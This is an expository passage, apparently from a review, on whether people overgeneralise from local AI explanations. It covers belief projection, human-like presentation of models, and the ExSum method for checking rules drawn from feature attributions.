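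The theory implies that an explanation could make readers either less or more likely to think of a model as being like a person. It could make the model less mysterious and so reduce the need to imagine a person. But it could also remind readers of people. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like voice and gestures among the features that lead people to anthropomorphise robots, and an explanation in conversational English might have a similar effect.

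Starting from oneself and starting from people in general can also give different predictions. An applicant who would never hold a job change against anyone may still expect a loan officer to do so. Belief projection means starting from oneself, by assuming that the other agent sees the case the same way. It is easier to test than starting from people in general, because researchers can ask people for their own view of a case and compare it with what they expect from the model.

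### Three robots and one algorithm

In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed that the wording of an explanation affects people's impressions of a machine. Their participants were 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course and 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers.

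All three robots took the same steps, chosen by a method called Q-learning, which learns a numerical value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday English, much as language models now do for their answers. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"). The third displayed the learned values without labels.

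Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved another chance after failing. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves. That robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that displayed numbers. People described the robot that gave reasons as having a personality and said they wanted it to succeed.

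Training in AI changed what people counted as human-like. The students saw that a few lines of code could make a robot announce its moves, and they ranked that robot as less intelligent than the one that gave reasons. The crowd workers' intelligence rankings did not differ significantly among the three robots.

Training didn't stop people from reading too much into the numbers. Students found the announcements easier to understand, but they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Some took the numbers as a sign that it was using an algorithm, although all three robots used one. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults in the robot, but a number shows only how highly the program rates an action, not how it arrived at that rating. Some crowd workers were impressed for a different reason. One said they thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand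 its output.

The study measured people's impressions of the robots but did not test whether they could predict what the robots would do, and the two can differ. One student wrote that the robot with the numbers "seemed to know what it was doing", but admitted not knowing what it would do in the future. The rankings may also exaggerate how much intelligence people saw. Ehsan and colleagues did not allow ties, so even someone who thought all three robots equally mindless had to rank one first. The students probably also differed from the crowd workers in age and other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

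### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, give a more specific account of how readers could go wrong. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday categories people use to explain what somebody did. Jacovi and colleagues take four of them from psychology and philosophy and illustrate them with a bank robbery and with a self-driving car that hits a wall:

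| Folk concept | The robbery | The crash |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation: how the actor sees the situation | He needed money | The speed limit is 50 km/h |
| Representation cause: what made the actor see it that way | An illness that was expensive to treat | A 20 km/h sign, and debris on the camera |
| External cause: what affected the outcome but not the actor's view | The bank's alarm was faulty | A hidden bump threw the car off the road |
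| Contrast case: what would have happened otherwise | Without the illness, he would not have needed the money | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly |

An explanation that covers all four leaves readers little to fill in, but most explanations of machine-learning models omit some. Jacovi and colleagues argue that readers then supply what is missing from their own experience. A feature attribution, for example, typically shows which parts of the input affected the output but not how the model represented them.

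Their example is a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. It classifies "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation marks the word "Mexican". A reader takes the mark to mean that the word influenced the model, and that a different word might have changed the result. The explanation doesn't specify which different word, so her choice depends on how she thinks the model interpreted "Mexican". She will compare the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" if she assumes the model took the word as the name of a country's cuisine, or with "Best fish I've ever had!" if she assumes it took the word as a type of food.

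Either assumption turns one marked word into a general rule. If the reader settles on national cuisines, she will expect the names of other cuisines to matter in other reviews. She may be right, but the mark gave her no reason to prefer this rule to the one about types of food. If she is wrong, she will find out only when she sees the model treat another review in a way she didn't expect.

The opposite gap occurs with explanations that name a concept the model has detected. In another of their examples, a model labels a photograph of a cat "carnivore", and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. The reader sees the cat's whiskers and assumes that the model responded to them. But the model may have responded to long blades of grass in the background, in which case it will also "detect whiskers" in pictures of animals that have none.

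Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if the reader's understanding of the model does not conflict with the model's behaviour in further cases. They expect readers to find conflicts and revise their understanding, preferably by querying the system. This suits an engineer who can run the model as often as she likes, but an applicant with one letter from a lender never sees a second case, so a mistaken rule drawn from that letter can last indefinitely.

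Jacovi and colleagues draw on earlier research into how people explain behaviour, but the reader in their examples is fictional, and they did not test whether real readers fill the gaps the same way. Even if real readers do, they need not be thinking of a person. Someone who pictures the review model as a list of words with points attached will also go beyond the explanation and conclude that "Mexican" always earns points. Folk concepts help explain why readers draw a general rule from a single marked word. To show that readers use themselves as the guide, researchers would need evidence that a reader's own opinion of the case changes what she concludes from the explanation.

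### When readers disagree with the highlighting

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English online reviews, with each word shaded in red. A deeper red meant the word had more influence on a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. After each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of its words had been to the model.

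The shading was random, with no real model behind it, so only a word's colour should have affected participants' answers. With almost 7,500 ratings, Schuff and colleagues could estimate the effect of each property of a word separately from the effect of its colour.

Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so participants mostly read the display as intended. But they rated strongly positive or negative words higher than more neutral words in the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants were partly answering an easier question, which was how important the word would be to them if they were judging the review. Some comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Another gave a lightly shaded surname a 1 and wrote that the model "probably didn't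 even notice the last name".

Two further studies tested how general the effects were. One used German sentences and a fact-checking task. The other used English reviews again but replaced the random shading with real attributions from Integrated Gradients.

| | English, random shading | German, random shading | English, real attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
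| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the participant had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the word's shade ranked within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| How positive or negative the word was | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word was | No | No | Yes |

("Yes" means that the property had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.)

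The effect of emotional words is the one that best fits belief projection, but it appeared in only one of the two studies that tested it. The study with real attributions had less chance of detecting it, because participants saw the ordinary shading for only a third of their sentences, giving about 3,000 ratings. Judging by their comments, the German participants also often mixed their own opinion with what the shading showed. Still, the evidence for projection is weaker than readers might infer from the 2022 study's discussion of anthropomorphism.

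Word length, the only property other than colour that affected ratings in all three studies, probably did so because a longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it. In the English study with random shading, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bar charts, the effect of length disappeared. If readers had given long words more weight because they thought a person would find them important, they should have done so with the bars too.

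*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) replicated the effect of word length using sentences from Wikipedia, with both random shading and SHAP values, and confirmed the effects of capital letters, grammatical role and the number of sentences already seen. People evidently misread highlighted text for reasons other than imagining that a person highlighted it, so a study that counts all misreadings as anthropomorphism will overestimate it.

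### The map a reader would have drawn

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula that predicts what people will conclude from a saliency map. They propose that people first guess that the model will label a picture as they would. People then compare the saliency map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more they shift towards thinking that the model chose it.

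The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the picture, *e* is the saliency map shown, and *c* is a label the model might have chosen. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the reader's guess before seeing the map, and *P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) is her guess afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels on offer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining term measures how well the map fits a label:

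$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\big]$$

The similarity *s<sub>c</sub>* compares the map shown with the reader's own map for label *c*. Yang and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products and dividing by the overall strength of both maps. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they mark entirely different areas. The number λ controls how quickly the fit gets worse as the maps diverge. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar.

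For one photograph in the study, the labels on offer were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose that a reader is 80% sure that the model will answer "toaster". The map she then sees has a similarity of only 0.2 to the one she would have drawn for a toaster, but 0.7 to the one she would have drawn for a quill. If λ is 4, the map fits "quill" better by a factor of exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. Her odds for "toaster" fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1, so she now thinks it 65% likely that the model answered "quill". (These numbers are invented, but participants' guesses for this photograph did shift from "toaster" to "quill", which was the model's answer.)

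To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and ResNet-50, a neural network that labels images. They deliberately chose photographs so that the network mislabeled most of them (59). For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the network had given. One was the correct label. The other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a label it often confused with the correct one. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. To find out what maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers asked 65 other people to mark the regions that were important for the correct label and 72 to do the same for the alternative.

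Without maps, participants expected the network to give the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. The maps helped them recognise its mistakes. With maps, the share of participants who guessed the network's answer rose by 14 percentage points for photographs it got wrong and fell by about 3 points for those it got right. The theory predicted a rise of 12 points and a fall of about 2, without using information on which answers were mistakes.

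Yang and colleagues then compared the full theory with three cruder versions. One left out the map and kept the initial guess. Another measured similarity by adding up the differences between the maps pixel by pixel. In the last, a map could count against a label even as it became more similar to the reader's own map for that label. The full theory predicted participants' answers better than all three on photographs the researchers had not used to set λ. Its mean squared error was lower by 0.014, 0.005 and 0.015 respectively, and all three differences were statistically significant.

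They also ranked the photographs by how many participants guessed the network's answer and compared this ranking with the theory's. The correlation was .86, which is high for a psychological theory with only one adjustable number. They had planned their main tests in advance, but not this calculation. The correlation also overstates the support for the theory, because the formula uses the real answers of the group without maps as its initial guesses. People tend to give similar answers about the same photograph with or without a map, so part of the correlation would remain even if the theory were wrong about how people use maps. The comparison with the version that ignores the map is better evidence on that point.

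It is less certain whether participants were projecting. The 73% fits belief projection, but it would also fit a belief that image classifiers are usually accurate, just as someone can trust a calculator to multiply correctly without assuming that it thinks as she does. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to use photographs that people often get wrong and check whether those people expect the model to make the same errors.

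The drawings raise a similar problem, because they don't quite show how the people who made them would have explained their own decisions. For the correct label, people were told to enclose the object, so their drawings show where it is. For the alternative, they were told to enclose the regions that "you believe the robot attended to", which gives their ideas about a robot. A participant might therefore have chosen "quill" because the highlighted region resembled one, without imagining how she would have explained anything, and the formula could predict her answer just as well. All three cruder versions also start from the same initial guesses, so the formula's better predictions don't show that those guesses come from projection.

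The theory also covers only one image at a time. Participants saw a map of a photograph and guessed the label of that same photograph, and the *x* in the formula never changes. Yang and colleagues did not ask anyone to use one photograph's map to predict another's label, so the correlation of .86 does not measure how people generalise. If people fall back on their own judgement for each new photograph, they may even carry over too little from the last explanation. The design came from an earlier experiment that taught people about a model with example images as well as maps.

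### Do people project less onto algorithms?

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found that people don't feel they understand human and algorithmic decision-making equally well, which suggests that they don't simply treat algorithms as people. In three experiments with about 400 crowd workers each, some participants read about a judge assessing the risk that a defendant would reoffend, a recruiter reviewing video interviews, or a radiologist examining scans for arthritis. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

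| Who makes the decision | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm reviewing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm examining scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

At first, people were much more confident that they understood the human than the algorithm, but most of that difference disappeared once they had tried to explain the decision. The illusion of explanatory depth was therefore larger for humans than for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that projection is part of the cause. People have a sense of how they would judge a defendant, and they assume that a judge does something similar.

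Another experiment tested this by changing how well participants thought they could assess a defendant's risk. Some read that ordinary people find this easy, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Before explaining, those told it was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for those told it was difficult. For the algorithm, the two ratings were almost identical, at 3.96 and 3.99. Confidence in their own ability made people think they understood the judge better, but had no visible effect on how well they thought they understood the algorithm.

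The same experiment produced a result that looks more favourable to projection onto algorithms. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own way of assessing defendants correlated at .76 with their ratings for the judge and at .48 with their ratings for the algorithm. However, some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones, which would produce a correlation without projection. The experiment that changed people's confidence avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight.

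In a further experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. The experiment measured the illusion of understanding by how far ratings fell after participants tried to explain the process. The writing task reduced the illusion for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. It did not significantly change the illusion for the algorithm (0.51 points without the task and 0.65 with it), probably because participants already knew they were different from an algorithm.

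These results count against the claim that people treat algorithms and humans alike, but they don't rule out the projection that Yang and colleagues describe. Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they understood a process, while Yang and colleagues asked them to predict an answer. Someone who feels she doesn't understand a neural network may still project her own answer onto it, expecting it to label a toaster as a toaster because she would.

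Participants in *The Human Black-Box* also had no explanation of how the judge or the algorithm reached a decision. Bonezzi and colleagues say that such information could narrow or widen the gap between humans and algorithms. A direct test would give two groups the same explanation of one decision, tell one group that a loan officer made the decision and the other that a model did, and ask both to predict the next decision. If people project more onto humans, the loan-officer group should be more confident that the next applicant will get the same treatment.

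## Does seeing the model as human-like cause the overgeneralising?

People might generalise from a local explanation because they picture the model as a person, or because they picture it as a computer program. Someone who thinks of a lender's model as a program has an even better reason to expect the next applicant to get the same treatment, because programs don't have moods or make exceptions as loan officers do.

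The older job changer at the invented lender learns that her job change lowered her score by 20 points, and she warns a younger colleague. At least three accounts would explain her warning. On the human-like account, she imagines that the lender has a reason, such as distrust of people who switch jobs. People's reasons are fairly stable, so she expects the lender to treat her colleague the same way. On the machine-like account, she imagines a formula that subtracts 20 points from any applicant who has changed jobs. On the pattern-seeking account, trying to explain something makes people look for a pattern that covers it and then overlook the exceptions, so it doesn't matter how she pictures the model.

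All three accounts lead her to the same wrong prediction, since the lender gives younger job changers 70. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need situations in which the predictions differ:

| Situation | Human-like account | Machine-like account | Pattern-seeking account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers make the model seem more human | People generalise more | People generalise less | No change |
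| People see a decision without an explanation | They guess a reason and generalise from it | They guess a rule and generalise from it | They generalise less |
| An applicant changed jobs because her employer closed | People expect some leniency | People expect her to lose the same 20 points | Depends on the pattern they found |

In the last row, the machine-like account leads to the right answer for an applicant over 30. The lender's model doesn't record why anyone changed jobs, so a good reason can't help the applicant.

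The human-like account makes these predictions only if readers imagine a consistent person. Someone who pictures a moody loan officer might generalise less than someone who pictures a formula. More than one account can also be true, for different readers or even for the same one.

### Judging a system by one answer

The best evidence for the human-like account comes from experiments in which people saw an AI system's answers but no explanation of them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system's ability much as a teacher judges a pupil's. Their theory has two parts. People place the system on a single scale of ability, and they assume that questions which are hard for humans are also hard for the system:

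$$\text{perceived difficulty} = w \times \text{difficulty for humans} + (1-w) \times \text{difficulty for the AI}$$

The weight *w* ranges from 0, for someone who judges the system without considering what humans find hard, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on what humans find hard.

An invented example shows what follows from the theory. Suppose that a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one answers 70% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, an observer should give the system a 40% chance on a hard question. Bayes' rule then gives these revised chances:

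| What the observer sees | Chance that the system is strong | Chance on a new hard question |
|---|---|---|
| It fails an easy question | 14% | 26% |
| It fails a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| It answers an easy question | 58% | 43% |
| It answers a hard question | 75% | 50% |

When judging a pupil, failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones are the most informative results. The same reasoning goes wrong for a system whose failures have little to do with what humans find hard.

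Dreyfuss and Raux found that the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school maths questions correctly, and that its success rate was practically unrelated to how many people got a question wrong. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on harder questions. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest.

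Participants also revised their expectations as the theory predicts. Each estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering one hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and then estimated again. Success on a question that 90% of people got wrong raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on one that only 10% got wrong. Failure on the harder question lowered the estimate by about 6 points less than failure on the easier one.

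People expected ChatGPT to perform like a person who was very good at maths. Their expectations fell about twice as steeply with difficulty for a randomly chosen human as for ChatGPT. They also thought ChatGPT was better at maths, so the difference in slope doesn't mean they only partly projected human difficulty onto it. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the slope for humans was almost the same as for ChatGPT.

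The two parts of the theory need separate evidence. Someone can believe that a system has one general level of ability without thinking of it as human, just as a buyer may assume that a car with a faulty radio is badly built throughout. Only participants' use of human difficulty to judge tasks suggests that they had a person in mind, and even that is uncertain, because they may have had no other way to judge difficulty.

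In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Everyone saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. The other group saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as advice on brands of baby food.

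The strange answers lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, 39% of parents who had seen strange answers asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that parents judged Dewey by human standards. But a parent who thought of Dewey as software could have reacted the same way, because a strange answer is also a common sign of a broken program.

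### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how human a system seemed, and of their experiments this one comes closest to testing cause and effect. Participants chose whether a random person or an AI system should answer maths questions. The system got 66% right at both primary and secondary level, while people got 78% right at primary level and 23% at secondary level. The best choice was therefore to give the primary-school questions to people and the secondary-school ones to the system.

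One group saw the system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw it described as a "black box", with no reference to a human. Everyone practised on 60 questions and saw whether each answer was right, then decided who should answer a final set containing both kinds of question.

In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave the system both kinds of question, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The black-box group also made the best choice more often (73% compared with 55%). Someone who ranks everybody on one scale of ability will see Morgan beat people at secondary-school maths and conclude that it must beat them at primary-school maths too.

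These groups had only 59 and 58 members. An earlier sample of about 300 people also gave the black box both kinds of question less often, as Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted, but didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants hadn't realised which questions were harder for people, so they labelled the school levels for the second sample.

The earlier sample provides more direct evidence about generalising. Participants linked the system's performance on easy and hard questions more strongly when it was called Morgan than when it was a black box. Before practising, participants who expected Morgan to do 10 points better on easy questions expected it to do about 4.5 points better on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. After 60 questions, the figures were 2.6 for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, which was too small to distinguish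 from zero.

But calling a system a black box both makes it seem less human and suggests that nobody can see inside it, which might discourage people from inferring anything at all. The black-box group also began with lower expectations of the system. The difference in how many people gave it both kinds of question remained after a statistical adjustment for those expectations, but the adjustment can't rule out every other effect of the wording. Neither group read that the system applied fixed rules, so the experiment didn't test the machine-like account.

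### People don't generalise everything

People are also selective about what they infer from an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples in which people predicted whether a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it did on another, and could then revise their prediction. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their predictions, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and used those more often. Because of this selection, the examples show which answers people generalise from, but not how often people generalise overall.

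A model trained on the examples predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It predicted little change when the questions were unrelated, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. Relying on similarity is sensible, but it can mislead people. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. People who had seen a correct answer to the first puzzle became more confident that the model would solve the second.

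In a smaller survey on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people's predictions were more accurate when the answers came from another person than when they came from a language model. Participants knew only that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, not which, so they had little choice but to use one method for both. That method worked better for people, but we can't infer from this how participants pictured the AI, or that they used the same method because they saw it as human.

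Two other studies partly support the human-like account. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices with the choices it actually made and with the average human choice. The predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice. People therefore expected the model to choose more like humans than it did, but this does not show that they expected it to be consistent across cases.

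*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. This overgeneralising need not come from seeing the agent as human-like, because most people know somebody who is very good at one thing, such as maths, and bad at another, such as cooking.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether a machine that makes human-like mistakes seems more predictable. They built equally accurate decision aids that made different mistakes. Some erred on the cases most people got wrong, some on the cases most people got right, and some at random. In the main experiment, 596 people used one of these aids to estimate ages from photographs, predict reoffending, or predict whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again.

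Participants rated the aids with human-like errors about 0.6 points more predictable, on a five-point scale, than the aids with the opposite errors. They also changed their minds 43% of the time when a human-like aid disagreed with them, compared with 26% for the other aids.

Participants may have been right to rate the human-like aids as more predictable. Those aids failed on the cases people find hard, and their advice matched participants' own first answers 74% of the time, compared with 43% for the opposite kind. Participants could therefore have predicted the human-like aids well by assuming the aids would give the same answers they had given themselves. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked only how predictable the aids seemed and did not ask participants to predict the advice, so the experiment can't show whether anyone generalised too far.

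All these studies concern generalising from answers or advice. An explanation such as "−20 for the job change" is more specific. It might make readers rely less on their picture of the system, because they no longer have to guess what affected the decision. It might also make them rely on that picture more, because it gives them a reason they can attribute to the system.

### Expecting a program to be consistent

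People also have beliefs about machines as machines. Psychologists call the ability to infer what other people think and want a theory of mind. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a parallel "theory of machine", meaning people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use and what they will do next. One such belief is that computers follow fixed rules. According to the article, designers wrote the rules of older systems, but current systems learn patterns from data.

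The belief that a program applies the same function to everyone is partly true, even for a model that learned from data. The invented lender's model does this. A reader goes wrong when she mistakes one part of the function for the whole. The older job changer's explanation shows the loss for people her age but not the gain for younger people. A reader may therefore overgeneralise because she knows that the model is a program.

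Xuan and colleagues' interviews about Alex's credit score can't show whether people overgeneralised because they saw the model as human-like. Someone who applied Alex's results to other applicants might have pictured either a formula or a consistent loan officer. The interviews also used only one model in one scenario, so they can't show whether a more human description would have changed how people reasoned.

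Reactions to mistakes might help separate the two accounts. If people think a program's mistake suggests a fault that will recur, while a person's can be a momentary slip, they should lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human.

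But people may also expect more of an algorithm than of a human, so a mistake surprises them more. When Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of answering a maths question correctly, 43% of the estimates were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for a human. A single mistake disproves an estimate of 100%, whatever people think caused it. To support the machine-like account, a study would have to start with participants who expect the same of the algorithm and the human, and then measure how far they extend a mistake to new cases.

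### Looking for a pattern

Some overgeneralising can't depend on how people see the model, because they are generalising about something else. In the investment game run by Bauer and colleagues, players who had seen LIME explanations kept treating competitive borrowers as bad risks after they no longer had the AI system. They could draw this conclusion about borrowers without any view on whether the system was like a person or a formula.

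Players who had seen only the system's predictions showed no such lasting change. This fits the pattern-seeking account, which predicts more generalising with an explanation than without one. But simple instruction would produce the same result. The bars showed competitiveness as a warning sign, and players may have remembered this as they would a tip from a colleague, without looking for a pattern themselves.

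In the lending study by Chromik and colleagues, participants searched for general rules, and some used exceptions to discover that features interacted. Looking for a pattern can therefore help people find its limits, at least when they can see many cases and test new ones, but an applicant with only one explanation has no exceptions to notice.

Xuan and colleagues partly blame the explanations. They call them "leaky" because readers can't see how an explanation was made but need to know this to interpret it correctly. Readers then fill the gap with an assumption. This is compatible with all three accounts, since the assumption could come from a reader's experience of people, her beliefs about computers, or the first pattern that seems to fit.

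### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Together, these results make it likely that a human-like presentation can make people generalise more about what a system is good at. They don't show that it makes people generalise more from an explanation, and they don't rule out the machine-like and pattern-seeking accounts.

A better test would introduce the same credit model to half the participants as an assistant with a name and a friendly manner, and to the other half as a program that calculates scores. Everyone would then see the same applicant, the same score and the same feature attribution in the same words. Only the introduction should differ, because if the assistant wrote "I was worried about your job change" while the program displayed "−20", the groups would be reading different explanations. The study by Ehsan and colleagues had this problem, because its three robots gave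 commentary that differed in content as well as in how human it sounded.

Half of each group would see only the applicant and the score, without an attribution. This would test the pattern-seeking account, which predicts that the explanation increases generalising by about the same amount however human the model seems.

Participants would next predict the scores of new applicants, with "I can't tell" as an option. Some of these cases should break the obvious rule, such as a younger job changer. Others should include a detail that would matter to a person but that the model doesn't record, such as an employer closing down. If participants who saw the assistant predict leniency more often in these latter cases than those who saw the program, they are probably reasoning as if about a person. If those who saw the program are surer that everyone will lose 20 points, that would support the machine-like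 account.

The researchers would also need to ask participants how human the model seemed and how accurate they expected it to be. Answers to the first question would show whether the introduction worked. Expected accuracy matters because the black-box description changed it, and people may extend an explanation further simply because they trust the model more. Giving both groups the same accuracy figure at the start would reduce this problem.

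Such an experiment would need far more people than the 117 in the second Morgan sample. If about half of one group applied the rule to the younger job changer, the experiment would need roughly 400 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups. The four combinations of introduction and explanation would therefore need about 1,600 people, and testing whether the effect of the introduction depends on the explanation would take even more.

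## When is it right to generalise from a local explanation?

At the invented lender, changing jobs lowered the scores of 30 of the 40 people who had done so. If the older job changer warns other applicants about changing jobs, she will be right more often than wrong. If she concludes nothing about anyone else, she will make no mistakes, but her explanation will not help those 30 people.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that people usually study explanations to answer broader questions about a model: whether it discriminates against a group, relies on an accidental pattern in its data, or has learned a scientific regularity that nobody knew about. These questions concern many cases, so anyone who uses local explanations to answer them has to generalise.

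Calibrated generalisation means applying an explanation to other cases only as far, and as confidently, as the model's behaviour warrants. A reader can apply it fully to a case with the same inputs. If the next applicant has also changed jobs and is also over 30, the lender's model receives the same information and returns the same score. Knowing how the model works can also justify generalising. The second invented lender's model adds up separate effects, so a job change that lowers one applicant's score by 5 points lowers any other applicant's by the same amount. A reader who knows neither that the inputs match nor how the model works needs evidence from other cases.

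### Measuring how well a reader generalises

Researchers can ask a reader to state a rule, then check the rule's coverage and precision against the model's behaviour. They can also ask the reader to predict the model's output on new cases, a method called forward simulation. Either way, they need to know how confident the reader is.

Suppose they ask, for each of the 40 job changers, how likely it is that the change lowered that person's score. They subtract the outcome (1 if the score fell, 0 if it rose) from each answer, square the differences and average them. The result is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts, and a lower one means better predictions.

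| The reader's answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 75% for everyone | 0.19 |
| 100% for people aged 30 or over, 0% for the rest | 0 |

A reader who is certain of her rule does exactly as badly as one who refuses to generalise. Answering 75% is better than either, but the older job changer can't get that number from her own explanation.

Like precision, the score depends on the test cases. If every applicant in the test were over 30, the reader who answered 100% for everyone would get a perfect score. When a model is usually right, people can also predict its answers well by working out the right answer themselves, without learning anything from the explanation.

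### Turning an impression into a rule

Zhou and colleagues developed ExSum (short for "explanation summary") to check the conclusions people draw from feature attributions. Their main example is a version of the language model RoBERTa that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One sentence described a script as "still memorable for some great one-liners" despite a shaky plot. The model classified it as positive, and SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02 and "shaky" −0.39. A reader might conclude that very positive words always count heavily and that words like "for" don't matter.

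To find out how well the model classifies positive sentences, people would test it on many of them rather than generalise from one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues report that it gets 97.6% of them right. ExSum applies the same kind of count to conclusions about explanations.

The first step is to state the conclusion as a rule that specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. For "memorable", the rule applies to all words that are at least as positive, such as "flawless" and "charming", and the range is 0.48 to 1. The dataset includes a rating of how positive each word is, so a program can find these words.

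The next step is to score the rule on many sentences. Coverage is counted in words here, and precision becomes validity, the share of the covered words whose attributions fall in the range. A rule could get perfect validity by allowing every value from −1 to 1, so ExSum adds a third score:

$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - P(\text{a randomly chosen word's attribution falls in the range})$$

| Range for very positive words | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
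|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The first rule is almost always wrong, because 0.48 is an unusually high attribution even for a very positive word. For the rule to be right 90% of the time, its range has to start just below zero, and about 71% of all words have attributions in that wider range. The reader can conclude that very positive words rarely count against a positive classification, but not that they usually count heavily in its favour.

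The conclusion about "for" holds more often but still fails often. Common words such as "the" and "of", which engineers call stop words, make up nearly half the words in these sentences. Zhou and colleagues tested the rule that stop words have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05, close enough to zero to ignore. The rule held only 64% of the time. To reach 90%, they had to widen the range to, on average, −0.07 to 0.12.

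The range of SHAP values for stop words leans positive, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to grammar. SHAP measures a word's influence partly by hiding the word. Hiding stop words makes sentences ungrammatical, and the model tends to classify ungrammatical sentences as more negative. So some of the measured influence of stop words comes from sentences that people wouldn't normally write.

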